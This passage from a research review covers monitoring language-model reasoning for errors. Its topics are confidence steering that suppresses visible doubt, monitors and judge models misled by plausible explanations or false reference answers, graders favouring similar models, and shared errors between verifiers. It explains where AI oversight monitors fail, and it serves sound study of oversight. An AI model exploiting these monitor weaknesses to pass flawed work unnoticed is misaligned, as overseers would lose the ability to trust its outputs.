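Cheng and colleagues then looked for what makes a model backtrack. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer. They then built a steering vector from the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings, as Simhi and colleagues had done with right and wrong answers. Adding the vector should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident.

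The confidence vector changed the ratings as expected, and it also changed the model's next word. In Qwen 3 32B, adding the vector lowered the probability of a backtracking word such as "Wait" by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 42 points. When the researchers kept adding the vector after an answer in the middle of a trace, the three models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. When they kept subtracting it, the models wrote about 2,500 more. Accuracy changed little in either case.

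The amount of visible doubt can change substantially while accuracy stays almost the same, which is a problem for monitors that treat backtracking as a sign of error. If a model backtracks less when it is internally confident, these monitors would probably miss its most confident errors, because those should show the least backtracking. Cheng and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they point out that steering shows what the vector can do, not how much models normally rely on it. They also saw models give up and settle for answers they were not confident in.

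Suppressing doubt did reduce accuracy somewhat when the model could have corrected itself. The researchers selected 65 wrong proposals by Olmo 3 32B on questions it had answered correctly in another trace, and continued each one four times. Without intervention, 16% of the continuations ended in the right answer. This fell to 11% with added confidence and rose to 18% with reduced confidence. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected if some backtracking is useful.

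Training that rewards or penalises the written reasoning itself can also hide signs of trouble. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that such training may make reasoning look more correct but reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

### Hedging in explanations and puzzles

Hedging may be more informative when a model makes a judgement in a sentence or two. Ahtisham and colleagues had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label teachers' remarks in maths lessons, for example as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning, and briefly explain each label. Across 30,300 labels, the explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "realize", than the explanations of correct ones.

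The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the words of an explanation whether the label was right. Its accuracy was 81.1%, with a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854. The paper is unclear about whether precision and recall refer to finding right labels or wrong ones. If they refer to wrong labels, they imply that the classifier caught 85% of the wrong labels and flagged 24% of the right ones; if they refer to right labels, it caught 76% and flagged 15%.

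Either of these would make a useful monitor if about half of the labels were wrong, as they were in the test. If only one in ten were wrong, between 28% and 37% of the flags would be right at the same detection rates. The classifier also learned many cues other than hedging. When an explanation said why a remark counted as restating, "verbatim" suggested that the label was right, and "clarify" suggested that it was wrong, because a teacher who clarifies an answer is doing more than repeating it. These words help identify mistaken labels in this task, but they don't express doubt and would be useless for another task.

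The result may also be somewhat inflated, because several models labelled the same remarks and the researchers apparently split the labels at random. The classifier could therefore have trained on one model's explanation of a remark and been tested on another model's explanation of the same remark. The classifier did worst on Claude's labels, where right and wrong explanations were harder to tell apart. The models wrote these explanations to justify their labels, so the findings may not carry over to reasoning traces.

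Wang reanalysed existing reasoning traces from six models on visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids, and on questions about relations between items. Wrong traces tended to be longer, so Wang adjusted for length, question and model when comparing them with right ones. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hesitation markers per 1,000 characters, or about four more words like "wait" or "hmm" in a trace of 10,000 characters.

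On the relational questions, wrong traces were instead more repetitive, with a share of repeated five-word sequences 7.4 percentage points higher and a less varied vocabulary. This result is based on only five to eight errors per model. On the visual puzzles, by contrast, the four models with the most data got 88% wrong, so a supervisor would do nearly as well by distrusting every answer as by using a monitor. The adjusted differences show that wrong traces contain more hesitation on average, but they don't measure how many errors a monitor would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

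Supervisors should also be careful about assuming that a long attempt is a sign of progress in a model, as it can be in a person. When Wang compared attempts at the same visual puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failures, and some people gave up after a few changes to the grid. The models' traces were longer when they failed.

### Visual questions

Reasoning can hide a model's uncertainty from a monitor that checks only the answer. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about whether particular objects appeared in photographs, all designed to lead the models to say yes. The study measured answer entropy, the entropy of the model's token probabilities as it writes the final answer. The table gives the AUROCs for separating wrong "yes" answers from right ones using answer entropy and trace entropy.

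| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | Answer entropy | Trace entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (writes no trace) | 51 | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B (only when it wrote a trace) | 17 | 0.602 | 0.608 |

Answer entropy works very well for the Qwen model that answers directly and not at all for the one that reasons first. Singal's explanation is that the reasoning model has already settled on "yes" or "no" by the end of its trace, so its answer entropy is very low whether the answer is right or wrong. Any remaining evidence of doubt is in the trace itself. On these questions, trace length was a better guide than trace entropy, with an AUROC of 0.710.

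On a small set of open-ended questions, answer entropy scored 0.467, slightly worse than chance, while trace entropy scored 0.733. When Singal combined the object questions with a harder set about illusions and charts, answer entropy scored 0.432 and trace entropy 0.786.

The combined figures are misleading, though. Trace entropy's 0.786 is higher than its score on either set alone (0.647 and 0.764). The harder questions produce both more errors and more uncertain traces, so a monitor can score higher on the combined data just by telling the two sets apart. Answer entropy's combined score is lower than its score on either set, and it was useful on the harder questions alone (0.662). Answer entropy therefore fails only on some tasks and models.

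The practical benefit was also smaller than the main result suggests. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 93.8% when Singal withheld its unclear answers and the 20% of its clear answers with the longest traces. But withholding the unclear answers alone raised it to 91.1%. The version that writes no trace reached 96.7% on the same share of questions when Singal used answer entropy to choose which answers to withhold.

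InternVL3 wrote a reasoning trace for only half of the questions. Its "yes" answers were wrong 13.1% of the time without a trace and 6.0% of the time with one, which makes it an exception to the idea that more reasoning means more errors. A monitor that flagged long traces would have passed the "yes" answers that were more likely to be wrong.

### Logic problems

Sourav and Balwani found failures on logic problems that looked more like stopping too soon. They gave five models logical formulas and asked whether any assignment of true and false to the variables could satisfy every condition. For example, a formula that requires both "A or B" and "not A or B" is satisfiable, because both hold when B is true, while one that requires both "A" and "not A" is unsatisfiable. A separate program checked the answers. The researchers used word patterns to label each sentence of a trace by its role, such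 as checking a condition, backtracking or stating the answer.

For satisfiable formulas, Sourav and Balwani compared 105 cases in which Llama 3 8B failed and Qwen3 14B succeeded on the same formula and prompt. The failed traces were less than half as long as the successful ones. The answer began 77% of the way through the failed traces, compared with 90% for the successful ones, and a larger share of the sentences in the failed traces was repetitive checking. Both sets of traces mentioned about as many of the formula's conditions, so the failures were not simply due to ignoring part of the problem. Sourav and Balwani call this pattern "premature verification collapse".

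Much of the difference in length comes from comparing two models with different habits. When the researchers compared Llama 3 8B's failures with successes by the larger Llama 3 70B, the failures were longer. The fairest test compares right and wrong traces by the same model on the same formula:

| Model | Backtracking sentences, wrong traces | Backtracking sentences, right traces | Average sentences, wrong traces | Average sentences, right traces |
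|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9% | 2.1% | 40.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 0.6% | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.2% | 0.9% | 26.6 | 30.7 |

Wrong traces never had more sentences than correct ones, and OLMo's had clearly fewer, so a limit on length would not have caught these errors. Backtracking was still more common in wrong traces, as it was in the mathematics problems, but much rarer overall. Llama 3 70B's wrong traces averaged about 0.6 backtracking sentences each (1.8% of 35.8), so probably at least a third had none. The rule that flags any backtrack would miss those errors, whereas it missed only about 2% of errors on AIME. This comparison is rough because the two studies define backtracking differently.

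Sourav and Balwani also built a warning score from the order and repetition of sentence roles. It flagged 80% of Llama 3 8B's incorrect traces, typically 23 sentences before the answer, but only 36% of Llama 3 70B's. They don't report how many correct traces it flagged at the same threshold, so we can't tell from either figure how useful the warning would be.

#### Using the wrong procedure

The models failed in a different way on unsatisfiable formulas. A model can show that a formula is satisfiable by finding one assignment that works, but to show that it is unsatisfiable, the model has to rule out every assignment, usually by dividing the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. The Llama and OLMo models often kept looking for a single assignment and then claimed to have found one. Llama 3 70B did this in 80% of its completed answers.

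A model can follow the wrong procedure without hesitating, because each step may look like sensible progress. Features of the whole trace separated these failures from correct answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91 even without features related to the answer. But features of only the text before the model committed to an answer gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing, so the pattern can help explain a failure afterwards but can't be used to predict it.

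Sourav and Balwani tried to correct Llama 3 70B's false claims by asking it to divide the formula into cases and look for contradictions. This corrected 44 of 52 claims, whereas asking for another careful attempt corrected six. However, the successful prompt also told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable, so the model could have done as well just by becoming more likely to give that answer. Repeating the test with satisfiable formulas would show whether the prompt also improved the model's reasoning.

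### Detection rates for quiet errors

None of these studies reports separate detection rates for quiet errors and visibly troubled ones at the same false-alarm rate. Those are the most important figures for monitoring coherent errors, because a monitor's overall score depends mostly on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of troubled errors and 10% of quiet ones. It catches 88% of all errors if 2% are quiet, as on the AIME problems, but only 50% if half are quiet.

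Quiet errors are also more common in some tasks than in others. In about one in ten failures on the visual puzzles that Ding and colleagues studied, the reasoning contained no questioning of the wrong belief. The share may be much higher on short factual questions, where a model can give a wrong name without writing any reasoning.

A fair test would need to define "quiet" without using the monitor's own signals. If a researcher calls a trace quiet because it contains no hesitation words, a monitor that counts hesitation words will miss it by definition. Human readers could instead judge how sure each trace sounds. Researchers could also divide errors by whether they recur across samples, as Tan and colleagues did. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi already have 100 traces for each of their 60 problems, so they could check whether wrong answers the model repeats come with fewer late bursts than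 wrong answers that vary.

These monitors might do better on such a test than the pharmacist's example suggests. A model could hesitate in every trace and still reach the same wrong answer each time. The monitors could then detect the hesitation, even though comparing the answers would not reveal the mistake.

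## Monitors that read the reasoning for errors

A second model can read a reasoning trace and look for a false step. This does not require signs of hesitation or a comparison with other samples' answers, so it could catch a coherent error from a single trace. The best models now find most of the errors in difficult physics and mathematics solutions, but weaker ones do little better than guessing. Even the best become much less reliable when the prompt presents the wrong conclusion as correct.

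### The task

The monitor receives the question and a trace with numbered steps, and must identify the first false step, if there is one. In the pharmacy trace, the first false step is the line that misreads the schedule, so a monitor that flags only "three boxes" has detected the error without locating it. A monitor that read the trace without the prescription would find no error.

Researchers usually score error detection and error location separately. For detection, they often use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces that the monitor flags and the share of sound traces that it passes. A monitor that flags every trace or none scores 0.5. For location, they count how often the monitor identifies the step that human or expert annotators labeled as the first false one.

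### Physics solutions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight monitors on 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question, and the researchers planted no errors.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them and debated its labels with GPT-5.5. The lead author then combined the two sets, settling disagreements without seeing which set each label came from. The two sets agreed on whether the final answer was right for 96% of the solutions they both covered, and on whether the reasoning contained an error for 79%. Where both identified a first false step, it was the same one only 51% of the time. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right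 answer but a false step.

Without access to the reference answer, the monitors averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844, flagging 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.795, and none of the other six reached 0.65. One of them, a DeepSeek model, flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones.

On average, the monitors identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. They marked 38% as sound, and in the rest they usually picked a later step. Uncertain labels explain some of the low rate. On the 19 solutions where both sets of labels and the final label marked the same step, the monitors found it 38% of the time.

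The results don't show how well these monitors detect self-consistent errors in particular. Each model wrote only one solution per question, so some of the errors might not have recurred in a second sample.

### Checking the argument or the answer

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the true answer and told them it was known to be correct. They also warned the monitors that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796, but the improvement in error detection came entirely from solutions with wrong answers. The percentages below are averages over the eight monitors.

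| Solutions | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right answer, false step | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no false step | 130 | 34% | 24% |

A monitor that has the true answer can detect a wrong final answer by comparing the two. This comparison alone would score 0.888 here, well above the average monitor, but it would miss all 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. On those 24, the monitors detected errors slightly less often when they had the true answer, though the difference could be due to chance.

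To find out how much the monitors depended on this comparison, the researchers changed only the answer that the prompt called correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they gave seven monitors the solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer, so the false answer did more than take away a useful hint. Stronger monitors were also misled. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one.

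Seeing the matching wrong answer also led monitors to miss errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had identified the exact first false step. The same monitors passed the solution as sound in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the matching wrong answer.

The reverse test used 50 sound solutions. When the prompt presented another model's wrong answer as correct, the share of solutions the monitor flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor identified a step in the middle of the argument as wrong, although the labels record no error there. A supervisor who read such a report would think the monitor had found a fault in the physics.

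Relying on a certified answer can be reasonable, because if the certificate is usually right, agreement with it is good evidence that the reasoning is sound. But a monitor's score when it is given the answer is a poor measure of how well it checks arguments, and certificates can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark and found that 16 had faulty reference answers. A system that used a majority vote as its reference would have a worse problem, because it would certify every self-consistent error. If "three boxes" won the vote among the pharmacist's ten samples, a monitor told that this was correct would probably pass the trace.

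Warning the monitor that its reference may be wrong can help it find errors, but can also increase false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested four models that checked whether documents were up to date using an incomplete record. The models tended to rely on the record and miss faults that they could have found in the documents. After a warning that the record might be wrong, three of the four found these faults again, but their false alarms also rose back to about the same level as without the record.

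### Right answers with false steps

The 24 solutions with right answers and false steps matter because nothing in the output reveals the fault, but most of the faults were harmless. In eight solutions, the model made the false claim while exploring or later repaired it. In seven, the claim was an aside, and in another seven, the final result didn't depend on it. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument's resonance. The model correctly answered that there would be a decrease, but explained it as a decrease in amplitude. The question was about frequency, which decreases because the mute adds mass.

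Yeadon and colleagues point out several limits. Twenty-four solutions are too few for a precise estimate, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them. The people and models that labeled the solutions knew the reference answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers studied ordinary physics mistakes, so their figures don't predict how monitors would handle reasoning that a model wrote to deceive them.

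Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) counted such cases on a larger scale in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used computer-generated school maths problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
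|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had a fault that the program could find without looking at the problem, usually text it couldn't parse. The other half had correct arithmetic and used only quantities that the trace had already defined, but they didn't fit the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. For example, suppose each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. A trace that adds 18 to the number of manatees, instead of to the number of glands, gets the right number of organs per manatee by an invalid step. The pharmacy trace has the same kind of fault, but its wrong quantity didn't happen to equal the right one.

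Luck probably explains some of the right answers in this experiment too. The problems use a form of arithmetic with only 23 possible answers, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The models were also thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so 31.6% is not an estimate for commercial models. The experiment still shows that a model trained only on valid reasoning can produce invalid reasoning when problems get harder, even with no incentive to hide anything. In another test, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening sentences of the training traces. With the lightest scrambling, the models were about as accurate as before, although none of their traces was valid.

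### Arguments that are too hard to judge

A monitor can also miss an error because it lacks knowledge of the subject. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often conflate whether a trace is faithful to the computation behind the answer with whether a particular monitor can use the trace to detect a fault. Even a perfectly faithful record of a mistaken argument about computer security helps only a reader who knows enough to see the mistake.

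The main example from Li and colleagues uses three open-weight models that looked for security flaws in code. In one model, they removed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random signals changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the model's computation, and they don't claim it proves that the reasoning traces are faithful.

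A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer, then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the same model, the jury's grade matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas grading everything as correct would have matched 53% of the time. Of the 34 analyses across the three models that humans had labelled incorrect, the jury graded only 4 as incorrect.

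One of the analyses it accepted concerned a program in C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a null character. The model claimed that extra null characters inside the text would make the program underestimate its length, reserve too little memory and overflow it when copying. This is wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it, so the copy fits. Each part of the argument sounds reasonable, and all three jurors accepted it, but both human reviewers rejected it.

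Stricter instructions did not fix the problem. When the jurors had to quote evidence from the code for every condition of a flaw, they graded almost no analysis as correct. The task was feasible, since an independent expert with the same information agreed moderately with the original labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The jury's kappa with either human was about 0.15. The strongest juror was GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

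### Whether fluent explanations sway the judge

The jury may have accepted the null-character argument because it read well. But experiments that vary the text while keeping the answer fixed suggest that polish matters less than whether the text gives a plausible reason for that answer.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models images, including medical scans, charts and photographs, each with a question and a proposed answer. The models had to accept or reject 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, with or without a supporting explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini.

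| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike. To separate leniency from skill, Cai and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory:

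d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, and a higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average rates in the table give a d′ of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain justification, so the judges were about as good at telling the answers apart in both cases, but they accepted answers more readily when given a justification. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a supervisor who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the judges were missing more errors.

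The extra leniency extended to answers that the judges had firmly rejected. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" when shown without an explanation, it accepted 36–39% when a plausible explanation was added and 10% when generic filler was added instead.

Two other results suggest that the judges were not responding to fluency alone. Generic filler made them slightly more likely to reject answers, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, from threats to dense information, but how rhetorical an argument was did not correlate with how many wrong answers it led the judges to accept.

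When judges saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points for open-weight models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more. Telling judges to be careful, or having them solve the question first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

Evidence from mathematics also suggests that style isn't the main problem. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a model had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard style without changing the logic. The model still badly misgraded 89% of them. Regrading the worst cases would probably produce some improvement even without the rewriting, so style probably explains very little here. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording barely changed the scores of two process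 reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, but that each model missed some kinds of corrupted logic.

The evidence from conversations is more mixed. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept a user's objection more readily when it includes reasoning, even flawed reasoning. But casually worded objections could be more persuasive still, even without reasoning, so tone can matter when the text comes from a user.

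A coherent error comes with a specific and plausible case for the wrong answer, the kind of text that misled the judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment. A monitor that reads traces can't avoid this text, because it has to check it.

### Checking every step

Monitors do better on some tasks when they have to give a verdict on each step. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. They labelled strictly, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

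GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.897 for deciding whether a whole solution was correct. It scored 0.706 when the prompt asked only for the first wrong step, and 0.767 when it had to judge every step and its first "no" counted as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 0.525 to 0.661 with the same change, but some weaker models did not improve. These scores are from 2025, and current models would probably beat them.

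The weaker checkers failed by approving nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one value. The human labellers caught this, but an open-weight checker marked the step correct without mentioning the gap.

The checkers did better when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting and 70.9 at its highest, on a stricter measure related to balanced accuracy. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks made almost no difference; a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the checks share.

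A monitor can judge each step with the whole solution in view or with the later steps hidden. In one test, Yeadon and colleagues showed monitors the physics solutions one step at a time, as if the monitor had to interrupt the model before it finished. Average balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and the monitors located 20% of the errors instead of 26%. Each extra step also gave them another chance to raise a false alarm.

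#### Errors that fit together

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring how well a monitor detects coherent errors. Its checker reads each new step together with the question and all the earlier steps, and checks it for six kinds of fault. The checker located the first faulty step in 92% of 600 traces, and raised false alarms on 2% and 6% of the correct traces in two other datasets. Its worst result was on logical fallacies, which the researchers describe as "internally consistent yet invalid". It found 77% of them, compared with 58% for the best competing method.

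This result is encouraging because a checker that finds three quarters of such errors is far more useful than a comparison of identical answers. But two thirds of the 600 traces came from deliberate attacks on the reasoning, which may leave more obvious faults than ordinary mistakes do. The breakdown by type is also hard to interpret, because the researchers say they drew 100 traces from each of six datasets, yet the overall score is exactly the unweighted average of the six scores by type, as if there had been 100 traces of each type. The 77% may therefore describe a different mixture of errors from the one in the 600 traces.

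A checker can do even better if it tracks what earlier steps established. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each step of a trace into a standard form, such as adding a fact, opening a case or ruling one out. An ordinary program then built a tree of these results and flagged any step that the tree did not support. In one logic puzzle, the reasoning model made an assumption at step 66 and contradicted it at step 90. A process reward model passed step 90 but flagged step 112, where the reasoning model rightly abandoned the case.

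Human annotators confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported, and ARBOR flagged 80% of all the unsupported steps they confirmed. Both figures were 9% for the process reward model. The comparison favours ARBOR because the process reward model was trained on mathematics, whereas ARBOR's program has each puzzle's rules and can compute whether a correct solution is still reachable. Few real questions come with that information.

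Formal proofs offer a similar advantage for questions about code. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove claims about whether two programs were equivalent, and a separate proof checker rejected false claims that the models had judged true. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's error messages, the share of correct proofs rose from 56% to 80%. All such methods depend on translating the problem accurately, and the model doing the translation could also misread the pharmacist's schedule.

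## Checks that bring in evidence from outside the model

The more independent a check's mistakes are of the model's, the more the check helps against coherent errors. If the pharmacist who misread "every other day" as "every day" asks a colleague who tends to make the same mistake, the colleague will probably confirm the wrong count of three boxes. A less careful colleague who makes different mistakes would be more likely to notice the error.

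Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as a formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. They call it a false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. Its rate is

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, they both accept about 2.5%. At worst, every claim that fools the better model also fools the other one, and they both accept 5%. An operator can therefore reduce false agreement by choosing a more accurate checker or one whose errors are less correlated with the model's.

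### Reading the answer with a second model

To detect more self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the model's own activations with a probe on another model's. Their cross-model probe works in four steps:

1. The original model, M, answers a question.
2. A verifier model, V, processes the question and M's answer without writing anything.
3. One probe converts M's activations into an error score, s_M, and another converts V's activations into an error score, s_V. The researchers train both probes on questions with known answers.
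4. A weighted average combines the scores:

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose the value that works best on a separate set of questions. If s_M is 0.2, s_V is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5.

Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. Errors that varied between samples remained easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.92.

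Tan and colleagues also compared four verifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions. Qwen's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on the self-consistent errors.

| Verifier | Best λ | AUROC of verifier's probe alone | AUROC of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

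The small verifiers' probes were slightly worse than Qwen2.5 7B's own probe, but combining them with that probe still helped, so they must have added some different information. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave the original model's activations zero weight, so the gain came from replacing its probe with a better one.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with probes on their activations, adjusted so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims according to their answers and 9.1% according to their probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, which lowered the p₁p₂ term from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation between the models' errors was about the same (0.25 for answers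 and 0.28 for probes). These models judged fixed claims, so the result may not apply exactly to a verifier that reads another model's answer.

Training a probe requires correct answers, which an operator may not have. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead measure how improbable the original model's answer is according to the verifier. Their score, cross-model perplexity, is

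exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the verifier gives to each token of the answer. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 2%, the score would be 50, compared with about 1.1 for an answer with a probability of 90%.

On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the original model's entropy. It failed when Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's entropy. The two models were about equally accurate and apparently had similar gaps in their knowledge.

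### How often models share mistakes

Tan and colleagues based their method on the finding that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Larger comparisons suggest that models share more mistakes than this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another test, where most questions had ten options, the paper compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

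Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this overlap, because when the key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct option count as sharing an error. Plausible wrong options also make models agree, but that is a real problem for monitoring because a checker may choose the same wrong option.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

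similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The models compared were more similar in the more accurate groups.

Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known right answers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

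Some evidence suggests that newer models share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 science questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, at 10 out of 14.

The overlap in models' errors also seems to depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1–0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.65. That study recorded only whether each answer was right, so two models could fail the same problem with different answers, which comparing the answers would reveal.

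#### Choosing a checker from another company

Using models from different families helps only slightly on average. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would do better to test particular pairs on the intended task than to assume that models from different developers make different mistakes.

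An operator can estimate the minimum rate of shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The test shows that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error, although the real figure is 10%.

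In the other four cases, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and the test can't count the error. Reversed questions, which expose some contradictions within a single model, have the same weakness. On three datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, but the test gave lower bounds of only 2–11%.

### How many errors survive a second opinion

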